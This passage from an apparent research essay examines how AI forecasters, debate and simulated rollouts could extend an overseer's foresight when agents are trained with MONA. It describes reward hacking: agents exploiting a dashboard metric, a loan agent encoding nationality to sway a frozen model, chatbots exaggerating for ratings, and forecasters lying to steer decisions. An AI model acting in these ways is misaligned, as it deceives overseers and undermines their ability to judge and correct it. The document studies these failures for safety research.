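The choice of questions can produce almost any horizon curve. Whoever answered them, accuracy would be high at every lead time for questions about whether large countries will still exist, and low for questions about lottery numbers. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, since nobody expects a forecaster to name the American president 25 years in advance. They readily accept the objection that this choice biases the results in the forecasters' favor.

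The accuracy of AI forecasters depends just as much on the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four language models, without access to news, on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 on each of six subjects. GPT-5 was right on 84% of questions on geopolitics but only 56% on finance and 52% on sport. On any one subject, the four models' accuracy differed by at most 16 percentage points. The samples are small and the models date from 2025, but the results suggest that accuracy can depend more on the subject than on the forecaster.

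Comparing two groups on the same questions is safer than reading much into the shape of either group's curve. Even then, good and bad forecasters will look alike on questions that everyone can answer or no one can.

Many tournament questions are also about whether something will happen by a certain date, and these get easier as the date approaches. Suppose a volcano has a 50% chance of erupting during a year, and the daily risk stays constant until it erupts. At the beginning of the year, the best forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. With 30 days left, the volcano has either erupted, which settles the question, or has only a 5.5% chance of erupting before the deadline. The expected score is now about 0.03, even though the forecaster has become no better at predicting eruptions.

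This effect could explain much of the improvement the Good Judgment Project saw as questions neared their closing dates. It cannot easily explain the gap between the two groups at 375 days, when both faced a full year of uncertainty. But the evidence for the flat stretch between 375 and 125 days is weaker, because questions open for over a year may have differed from the rest.

Tetlock's questions have the opposite problem, since they cover a longer period as the lead time grows. Pakistan's test in 1998 came a year after the second round of forecasts, yet predicting it counts as a success at five, ten and 25 years. Across both rounds, the 25-year proliferation questions had five positive answers. Only one of these, North Korea's test in 2006, came more than ten years after the forecast, and only for those who had forecast in 1988. On borders, four of the nine changes came after more than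 ten years. The border questions were therefore a harder test of long-range foresight, which may be part of the reason that accuracy on them fell faster. Specialists still deserve credit for correctly expecting many countries to stay non-nuclear for 25 years.

A cleaner test would keep the forecast period fixed and vary only the lead time, for example by asking forecasters each month about the same week in the following year.

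### How accurate AI forecasters have become

The best AI systems now forecast short-range public events about as well as the best people. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

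Superforecasters last gave forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that only AI systems have answered. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment notes that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It also asks how far the AI systems simply follow market prices. In one earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

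ForecastBench gives a recent market price with each market question, so an entrant could get a respectable score by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came closest, and each beat the market when tested separately. Dominus considers those separate tests fair because others had singled out both entrants in advance.

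The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 rather than 0.077). Even so, most entries seem to have added nothing to what the traders already knew. An overseer can therefore learn little from their scores about how well the same systems would forecast something that nobody trades on.

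The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the old human baseline by recruiting professional forecasters each season and hiding their forecasts from the bots. On its head-to-head score, 0 means that the bot and professional teams tied, and a negative number means that the bots did worse. A team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, on 99 questions that resolved between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

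People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, but these standings are consistent with the larger comparisons.

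### AI accuracy at different lead times

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models' forecasting skill lasts as the lead time grows, which overall scores do not show. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, used 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model gave forecasts at several times before each event resolved. The models all received the same news summaries and current market prices, so any difference between them came from how they used that information.

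Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when questions were far from resolution, but the market overtook them close to resolution because traders took in breaking news faster. The models therefore did worse at short range mainly because they lacked fresh information, which better reasoning could not have supplied. Their lead at longer range suggests that a good forecaster could infer more from the evidence than the market price yet reflected.

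This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about foresight over months or years. Sport made up 76% of the events, and the lead times were short. The models also saw the market price, so they only had to improve on the traders' forecast. Early prices may be easy to improve on if few people have traded yet. Dominus found something similar on ForecastBench, where entrants did best relative to the market on questions priced close to 50%. In both cases, AI forecasters seem to add most when traders are furthest from settling on an answer.

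Another rough curve comes from models whose knowledge is out of date. A model that cannot look anything up forecasts from the date its training data ends. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and other research, cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle in which accuracy fell over four years, as training data aged, by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Supplying news articles reduced the decline but did not remove it, so missing information explains some of the loss. The rest could be due to poor use of the articles or to facts they did not contain. The decline may also overstate the loss of foresight, if the models had already read the answers to the earliest questions.

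Such leaks make it very hard to test AI at long lead times. Tetlock could wait 25 years and then score his participants, but researchers cannot score a five-year forecast from a model released in 2026 until 2031. They can ask the model about past events instead, but it may already know what happened, and telling it to forget does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcome. It gives this problem as a reason to doubt several early claims of superforecaster-level accuracy.

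Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from three AI forecasting companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and lets readers filter them by horizon. These forecasts will give better evidence as the more distant events resolve and researchers can check whether the groups' accuracy differs more or less at longer horizons. For now, the argument that more skilled AI forecasters can see further than a year ahead rests largely on an analogy with people.

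### From public events to an agent's actions

The most useful finding for an overseer is that the future often remains predictable well beyond the point where ordinary people can predict it. If an ordinary overseer makes good use of advice from an AI that forecasts as well as a superforecaster, their horizon on questions of this kind could lengthen from about a year. Tetlock's results suggest that the gain would be largest on subjects whose causes somebody already understands, and small or absent elsewhere.

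Forecasting tournaments are mostly about public events over weeks or months, with news coverage, a clear rule for settling the answer and often a market price. An overseer of an AI agent may instead have to judge which of two database designs will cause less trouble in three years, with no news coverage or market price to help. When ForecastBench's organisers ran their own simple models on market questions, the models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The models also had no news, so a modern research agent should do much better, but the result shows how much a forecaster's accuracy can depend on other people's work.

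Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants may be closer to an overseer's judgments. Staff write them quickly while recommending a grant, often in imprecise terms and rarely with a clear base rate. For these reasons, the organisation thought its forecasts might be less accurate than those in Tetlock's studies. An overseer who scores thousands of steps would have even less time for each one.

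Ordinary forecasting scores also do not measure how well someone ranks actions. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success if the agent takes action A and 35% if it takes action B. One forecaster says 60% and 55%. Both estimates are 20 points too high, so A still ranks first. Another says 37% and 38%, which are both within three points of the truth but rank B first. The second forecaster would get better Brier scores, yet training on that forecaster's approval would teach the agent to choose the worse action.

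Tournament organisers can discover such mistakes about public events because every question eventually has an answer. An overseer who approves B, however, never sees what A would have led to. To find out whether an AI forecaster ranks actions well, researchers would need to try both actions in many similar cases and compare the average results. These trials would take years for actions whose effects are that slow to appear.

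## Overseers who take advice from AI forecasters

An overseer who cannot predict far enough ahead could consult AI forecasters before judging each step. Suppose a company sells software subscriptions to 1,000 customers at $20 a month each and is training an AI agent to manage its prices. The agent proposes raising the price to $24 and letting customers pause their subscriptions for up to a year, and it attaches an argument in favour.

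Before the company changes anything, the overseer asks several AI forecasters what would happen over the next year if the company adopted the proposal and if it left the price alone. Other AI advisers may argue for and against the change. The overseer weighs the forecasts and any arguments and sets the approval reward, and training adjusts the agent accordingly. The company may then adopt the new price, but the results don't affect the reward for that proposal.

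MONA permits all of this, and AI forecasters could make it practical to use such advice on thousands of steps. But the approval reward will reflect longer-term consequences only if the advice improves the overseer's judgement or the overseer defers to it.

### Does advice improve human judgement?

An early experiment found that people forecast more accurately with advice from an AI model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Some participants could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts. Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the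 superforecaster assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison between the two assistants. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The noisy assistant's benefit is still surprising, because when the researchers asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, its answer was 471% too high. Perhaps many participants had little idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a rough figure helped. An overseer who knows the business well would gain less from such help.

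People do not always use good advice well. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Each person gave their own forecasts. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.147 for people without AI, 0.055 for the models alone and 0.035 for the market.

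Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answers scored 0.104. The nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The other nine reasoned back and forth with the model and scored 0.038, better than any of the four models alone. The average across all 42 people was about 0.136, hardly better than the average for people without AI.

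The nine successful collaborators had unusually high scores for curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted how accurate people were without AI, but not with it. This was a small pilot, and Ming defined the groups only after seeing how people worked, so it cannot show whether teaching overseers to work like those nine would make them as accurate.

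In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) set a task closer to an overseer's, because it involved ranking options. People and language models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best of three investors with MBA training got 67% right, and a crowd of 346 managers got 56%.

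On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining their rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds human judgement to a better AI forecast as a final check and loses accuracy. However, they combined the rankings afterwards, so the investor and the model could not learn from each other. With only 30 projects, some of the gap between the investor and the model could also be luck.

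People may improve AI forecasts more over longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail sales forecasts in which AI alone did best over short, uncertain periods, but human involvement improved accuracy over long periods in stable markets. This is encouraging for an overseer who has to predict subscriptions a year ahead in a steady business, but less so for decisions whose effects are both distant and uncertain.

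AI forecasters can also advise one another before the overseer sees their forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models answer 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then answer again. When the three were different models with the same information, their logarithmic loss fell by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. Three copies of one model did not improve. An overseer should therefore consult different models, but letting them see each other's answers seems to add only a little.

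### When a person improves on the AI

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way to combine human and AI decisions. A person and an AI independently choose between two options, such as two prices. If they agree, their choice stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The people therefore overrule the AI only when both disagree with it.

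Suppose each person is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $m$, and all their errors are independent. The procedure is more accurate than the AI alone only if

$$m < \frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two people are right when they agree. For people who are right 60% of the time, it is 69%, so they would lower the accuracy of any AI that is right more often than that. If both people were as good as the best Kickstarter investor, the limit would be about 80%, just above Gemini's 79%, and the gain would be less than one percentage point. Berger and colleagues find that correlated errors leave even less room for improvement.

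In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), having people take only the cases on which the AI was unsure made ratings of conversations about 3% more accurate than the AI's own. Giving those people AI assistance made almost no difference. The best accuracy with assistance was 90.7%, compared with 90.4% without it. This method works only if people are better than the AI at the cases they take, as they were in this study. With forecasts of distant effects, the cases on which the AI is unsure may be just as hard for the overseer.

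As AI forecasters improve, an overseer who adjusts the forecasts will often make them less accurate, and could do better by always accepting them. The overseer's foresight horizon would then match the forecaster's, but only because the overseer relies on forecasts they may not understand. MONA's safety comes largely from limiting the agent to plans that make sense to its overseer. An overseer who rejects every forecast they cannot understand keeps that protection but gains much less foresight.

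Overseers can also learn from a forecaster's advice. If the advice includes the claim that customers who pause a subscription rarely return, the overseer can check this in the company's records and will judge similar proposals better in future. This learning extends the overseer's own horizon, but only as far as they can follow and check the reasons for the advice.

Beyond that point they have to rely on the forecaster's track record, which will consist mostly of short-range forecasts.

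### Relying on a more powerful predictor

Farquhar and colleagues list delegation to "a more powerful predictor" as one way of constructing approval. The agent's plans then need to make sense only to the predictor, so the agent can learn strategies that the overseer would never have approved alone. But the overseer now faces a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you to act in your interests.

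Even an honest, accurate predictor can cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from their loan task, in which the agent gets a higher reward if its summary secretly reveals the applicant's nationality. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward, but they would have no reason to mention that the designers didn't want the agent to use nationality. The overseer would see only the high forecast and would unknowingly reward the hack.

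The same thing could happen with the pricing proposal. Suppose the company judges its pricing by the subscriber count on a dashboard, which includes customers who have paused. The forecasters know this, but the overseer does not. The table gives accurate forecasts for a year from now.

| | Leave the price at $20 | Charge $24 and allow pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers on the dashboard | 850 | 920 |
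| Customers paying | 850 | 700 |
| Monthly revenue | $17,000 | $16,800 |

If the overseer asks only what the dashboard will show, the forecasters will predict 850 and 920. The proposal then gets a high approval reward, even though it would lose the company revenue and paying customers. After enough rewards like this, the agent will learn to add a pause option to all its proposals, whether or not it represents how the dashboard works. An unaided overseer who knew nothing about the dashboard would have had no reason to favour pauses so strongly, so in this case their ignorance would have protected the company.

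### Better questions and checkable reasons

The overseer could avoid this mistake by asking about consequences the company values, such as revenue and the number of people still using the software. The forecasts would then support leaving the price alone. This remedy is easy to apply and probably prevents many hacks of this kind, but the overseer has to think of the right questions. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, since it would look good for a while if customers were paying only because they could not find out how to cancel.

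Training a forecaster to answer the better questions is also harder, because the company has years of dashboard figures but may have no records of whether customers were glad they had subscribed. The overseer could instead ask how they would judge the proposal if they later learned everything about its effects. That question covers hacks nobody has thought of, but to provide the training data, someone would have to investigate the effects of many proposals in full, and the investigators could make mistakes.

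Another remedy is to ignore any forecast that comes without reasons the overseer can check. To justify the figure of 920, a forecaster would have to explain why so many customers would stay, and a careful overseer could then look up how the dashboard counts them. Checking an explanation is often easier than finding it, so this could extend the overseer's foresight without requiring blind trust. However, the overseer would have to ignore some accurate forecasts because their reasons are too complicated to check. A forecaster can also give an explanation that is plausible but incomplete, such as that flexible plans reduce cancellations, which is true here but leaves out that many of the remaining subscribers pay nothing.

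### Debate and persuasion

Debate could reveal what an explanation omits. One AI adviser argues for the proposal and another against it, and training rewards each for convincing the overseer. The opposing adviser then has an incentive to point out that the dashboard counts paused customers, and the overseer only has to confirm it. Debate suits MONA because it can focus on one proposed step. A debate about the results of a whole year's work would give the advisers far more places to hide a mistake.

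This method works only if a true objection is usually easier to defend than a false one. That seems likely when the overseer can check the facts, as with the dashboard, but is less clear for a claim such as "customers will resent this in three years". Advisers that are copies of one model may overlook the same objections, and copies of the agent might favour its proposals.

Schneider and Schramm report that earlier studies found debate between models useful on mathematics and logic problems, whose answers are easier to check than forecasts. The models in their own study cooperated by sharing their reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about competing advisers.

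A greater worry is that the overseer will believe the more persuasive adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first study, AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could earn bonuses for success.

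The human persuaders in these experiments were experts, but the audience was ordinary people who take online surveys, so the results do not show that AI can easily sway an expert overseer. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0. Some of the arguments may also have been good, in which case being persuaded by them was not a mistake.

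The way the AI persuaded people is more worrying for an overseer. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed largely unable to spot inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer who asks for detailed explanations could therefore become more confident without being better informed.

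Limiting how much advisers can write may help. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of about human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. It was still as persuasive as some very skilled people. An overseer could go further by allowing each adviser only a few claims and having someone check every one.

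In a debate, both advisers would be equally persuasive, so their effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, because each person in their experiments talked to only one persuader at a time. They found that the AI's effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would come too late to help an overseer who sets the reward the same day.

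### Learning from past outcomes

The obvious way to train forecasters is on what happened after earlier decisions. Outcome-based training also learns from outcomes, but it reinforces whatever the agent did when the agent itself succeeds, even if nobody knows why it worked. A forecaster trained on other companies' records learns what usually follows a price rise, and the agent is rewarded based on that knowledge. If the agent stumbles on a new trick that works, it gets no reward for it unless the forecaster can predict in advance that the trick will succeed.

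The difference shrinks if the company keeps retraining the forecaster on the agent's own results. Suppose the company accepts the pause option and the dashboard count rises. After retraining, the forecaster predicts higher counts for proposals with pauses, so the agent gets more approval for them. MONA's requirement that no proposal be rewarded based on its own outcome is still met, but over several rounds the agent learns from past outcomes to exploit the dashboard. To prevent this, the company could train the forecaster only on decisions the agent had no part in, although the forecaster would gradually go out of date.

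Heath tried a simple form of learned approval in the gridworld where an agent can block a camera. Heath trained two classifiers on recorded runs, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

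The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and it usually failed, which gave it few chances to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack to learn from, and a company would have none for a hack it had never noticed.

### When forecasts influence outcomes

Training on past outcomes is safest when forecasts cannot affect what they predict, but a forecast that nobody acts on would be of little use to an overseer. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects what it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of inflation. If people expect prices to rise, they may buy goods early and so push prices up.

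Suppose the company's sales team sees the forecast for the new price and works harder if success looks likely. Let the true probability of success be $0.1 + 0.8p$ when the forecast probability is $p$. An honest forecaster must then say 50%, the only forecast that matches the true probability once the team has seen it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes, given that they have made it.

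The expected Brier score for the honest forecast is 0.25. Forecasting certain success would raise the true probability of success to 90% and improve the expected score to 0.10, while forecasting certain failure would lower that probability to 10% and earn the same score. The forecaster therefore does best by exaggerating in either direction. Chan proves more generally that scoring rules that normally make honesty the best strategy, such as the Brier score, fail to deter this kind of manipulation.

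The overseer can remove one source of influence by asking for a separate forecast for each option, since these forecasts already take the decision into account. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains how this can reward a forecaster for lying. Suppose price A has a 50% chance of raising a company's profits and price B a 25% chance, and the overseer will choose whichever looks better. If a forecaster reports both chances honestly, the overseer chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the overseer chooses B and never discovers the lie, because A is never tried. The forecast for B is accurate and less uncertain, so the expected loss falls to 0.562.

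A forecaster that learns only from past decisions cannot reduce its loss in this way during training, because its forecasts cannot change what has already happened. Hudson argues that it might still steer decisions later. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score and keep doing so once its forecasts affect events. A company that keeps replacing forecasters with more accurate ones could also end up selecting those that steer it towards predictable options, even if nobody trained them to.

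Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the company towards a more predictable option, because that makes the task easier for its rivals too. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster falsely gives price A a 20% chance and an honest rival gives it 50%. An overseer who acts on the more optimistic forecast will choose A, and the liar will have an expected loss of 0.916, compared with 0.693 for the rival. Hudson proves that under such rules the overseer chooses the best option. In a toy experiment, this scoring removed manipulation that models had already learned.

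The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and tries to beat the others. In practice, one forecaster may know something the rest do not, and an overseer who always acts on the most hopeful forecast would then be easy to mislead. Copies of one model might also make the same false forecast for A. The company would then choose B, and the copies would all get the same score.

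## Overseers who use simulated outcomes

A forecaster gives the overseer a conclusion, such as 920 subscribers after a year, while a simulator shows one way the year might go. In the pricing example, language models could play the company's 1,000 customers while ordinary software keeps the accounts. The overseer would start the simulation just after the proposed price rise, run it for a simulated year, and look at who cancelled, who paused and who kept paying. Playing the task forward like this is called a rollout. It could help the overseer see further ahead because people often recognise bad results that they could not have predicted.

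A single rollout shows only one of many possible years, so the overseer has to compare averages. If the result varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then after $n$ runs of each option the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

In the earlier example, leaving the price alone brought in $17,000 a month and the proposal brought in $16,800. If the standard deviation across runs is $1,000, ten runs of each option give a standard error of about $450 on the difference between their averages, more than twice the $200 difference itself. A thousand runs of each reduce the standard error to about $45, which is enough to rank the options.

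Extra runs remove only the effect of chance. If the simulated customers accept price rises too readily, every run has the same fault and the average will still be wrong. Large simulations also take a lot of computation. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating populations, needs about 275,000 calls to a language model to take 19,235 simulated people through 15 steps. At that rate, judging one proposal with the 2,000 runs above would take nearly 29 million calls.

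### Who acts in the simulation

If the task has further steps, someone has to take them in the simulation. It could be the overseer, a frozen copy of an AI model, which training no longer changes, or the agent in training. The approval reward is then the average later reward when this actor, $\mu$, takes over after step $i$:

$$r^{A}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\, r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \cdots + r_T \,\right]$$

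The choice of $\mu$ can reverse what the agent learns. In the earlier example, the agent writes tests and then a program. The table takes the overseer's scores for the tests and adds the reward for the program that somebody writes in the simulation.

| Who writes the simulated program | Total for thorough tests | Total for easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no simulation) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The overseer, whose program passes every test | 1.7 | 1.6 |
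| The overseer, whose program fails a fifth of the thorough tests | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The agent, which exploits easy tests | 1.2 | 1.6 |

An overseer who acts in the simulation will not deliberately write a program that is only good enough for easy tests, so this design does not reward hacks that an honest person would be very unlikely to complete. But an honest person who makes ordinary mistakes can complete a hack without noticing, and then easy tests earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues add that the agent would gain by nudging the overseer towards completing the hack. A person also cannot act out thousands of simulated years, so in practice a model would have to act in their place.

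A frozen model takes much less compute to run and cannot learn to collude with the agent. But its patterns of behavior stay the same, so the agent can learn to exploit them.

If the agent itself acts in the simulation, MONA loses most of its protection. The total reward for a step becomes the immediate reward plus the average of everything the agent will earn later, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises without discounting. With a perfect simulator, the agent has the same incentives as in outcome-based training. The main difference is that it makes its mistakes in the simulator.

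An imperfect simulator removes only the hacks it fails to represent. If it counts paying customers correctly and contains no dashboard, the agent gains nothing by adding pauses. The overseer can't rely on this, because the simulator's makers rarely know which hacks they have left out, and each improvement in accuracy may restore one. Errors can also create hacks that would not work in reality. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models simulating software environments, warns that agents trained in wrongly simulated environments learn from corrupted rewards. For example, if simulated customers never cancelled, the agent would learn to keep raising the price.

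### The loan experiment with a frozen model

In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, the agent writes a summary that must not reveal the applicant's nationality. In their main experiment, a language model rated each summary. They also tried a variant in which a frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent still trained with MONA.

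Reward hacking returned, with the agent soon learning to write summaries whose tone depended on nationality. The frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the stated nationalities, as in the main experiment. The swap changed the agent's score when approval came from rollouts, but not when it came from the rater.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as multi-step hacking, since the summary earns reward only through a later decision. One could also call it single-step, because the frozen model never changes and so works like part of the reward for the summary. An experiment in their appendix supports both descriptions. They gave a frozen model the summaries from ordinary training and compared its rewards with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent, so the summaries must have been influencing an untrained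 reader. They call this early strategy single-step. Later the agent learned a scheme that it could decode much better than the frozen model could. Using a frozen model therefore seems to prevent the agent from developing a private code, but the agent can still learn to write summaries that sway the frozen model.

The experiment was small, with rollouts of only one decision each, and its scoring treated decisions based on nationality as correct. An overseer who checked the simulated decisions for fairness might have been harder to fool. But each summary looked ordinary on its own, and only swapping the nationality revealed the pattern. An overseer who already suspected that nationality mattered could catch this hack by using a simulator to run such swaps before approving anything.

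### The case for showing consequences

An overseer who sees no consequences is vulnerable in another way, because an agent can earn approval by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots trained on people's ratings. Someone who rates shopping advice straight after the conversation is rating their own expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues' remedy is hindsight simulation, in which the user makes a decision, a model simulates how it turns out, and an evaluator then gives the rating.

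The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as it has no access to what the chatbot told the user. Its errors are independent of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot gain by distorting its claims.

Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead the simulation must look. Suppose each step's reward lies in a range of width $R$, and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Stopping after $N$ steps then misjudges the difference in value between two policies by at most

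$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result does not account for errors in the simulation itself, which usually grow with the number of steps simulated.

In the main test, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products, such as televisions, whose features they could not see. A customer's true utility was −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, their utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. A larger language model stood in for the human evaluators and simulated the outcomes. Training on immediate ratings led to an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. With hindsight simulation, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility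 was 0.18. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes instead, average utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one way or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
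| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

These gains are large, but they are not evidence that simulation can predict distant outcomes. A television's resolution is already fixed on the day of purchase, so the simulation only had to supply a hidden fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

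Farquhar and colleagues reply that this kind of deception is a single-step hack, and that feedback based on outcomes again allows multi-step hacks, as in their loan task. For very capable future systems, they would keep feedback based on foresight and address deception in other ways, such as helping overseers judge single actions better.

The two experiments are compatible. In the shop, the evaluator learned whether customers got what they needed, so a chatbot that steered customers towards a high score was doing its job. In the loan task, the score itself was wrong. Rewarding simulated outcomes seems reasonable when the overseer knows what a good outcome is and would notice a bad one in the simulation. An overseer can easily do this when a customer buys a television, but it is much harder to do for a year of pricing decisions.

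### How faithfully AI simulates people

A pricing simulation's accuracy depends on how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of these conversations, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

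The simulation was fairly accurate for parents who eventually paid, but not for those who didn't. The classifier counted 25.1% of the non-buyers' real messages as resistance, compared with 13.5% of their simulated ones. They seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Real non-buyers often said they were busy, while their simulated versions asked about the price.

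The simulation overstated customers' interest much more after a sales pitch than after a neutral question. After the neutral question, 3.5% of real customers and 4.7% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After the pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. An overseer who only ranks actions could ignore an error that was equal for all of them, but not this error. Approval based on the simulation would therefore teach an agent to pitch too often. Chen told the model playing the customers that it could be uninterested or impatient. This made its behaviour about right on average, but it still could not predict which customers would lose interest, and it became too resistant when it played eventual buyers.

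Chen tested only the next message, in one unusual market, and expects errors to be worse in longer simulations. The excess cooperation also appears outside that market. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. On an index where 100 is perfect agreement with people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so general progress in AI may not be enough to fix the problem.

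Simulations are more accurate when they draw on more information about each person. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers built AI agents from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. The agents predicted people's survey answers 83% as well as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for agents given only demographic facts. Predicting survey answers is much easier than simulating a year of someone's behavior, though. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which uses long records of real activity, simulated users tended towards a positive average person, with less variety and fewer negative or rare actions. An overseer relying on such a simulation to warn of an unusual disaster would be likely to miss it.

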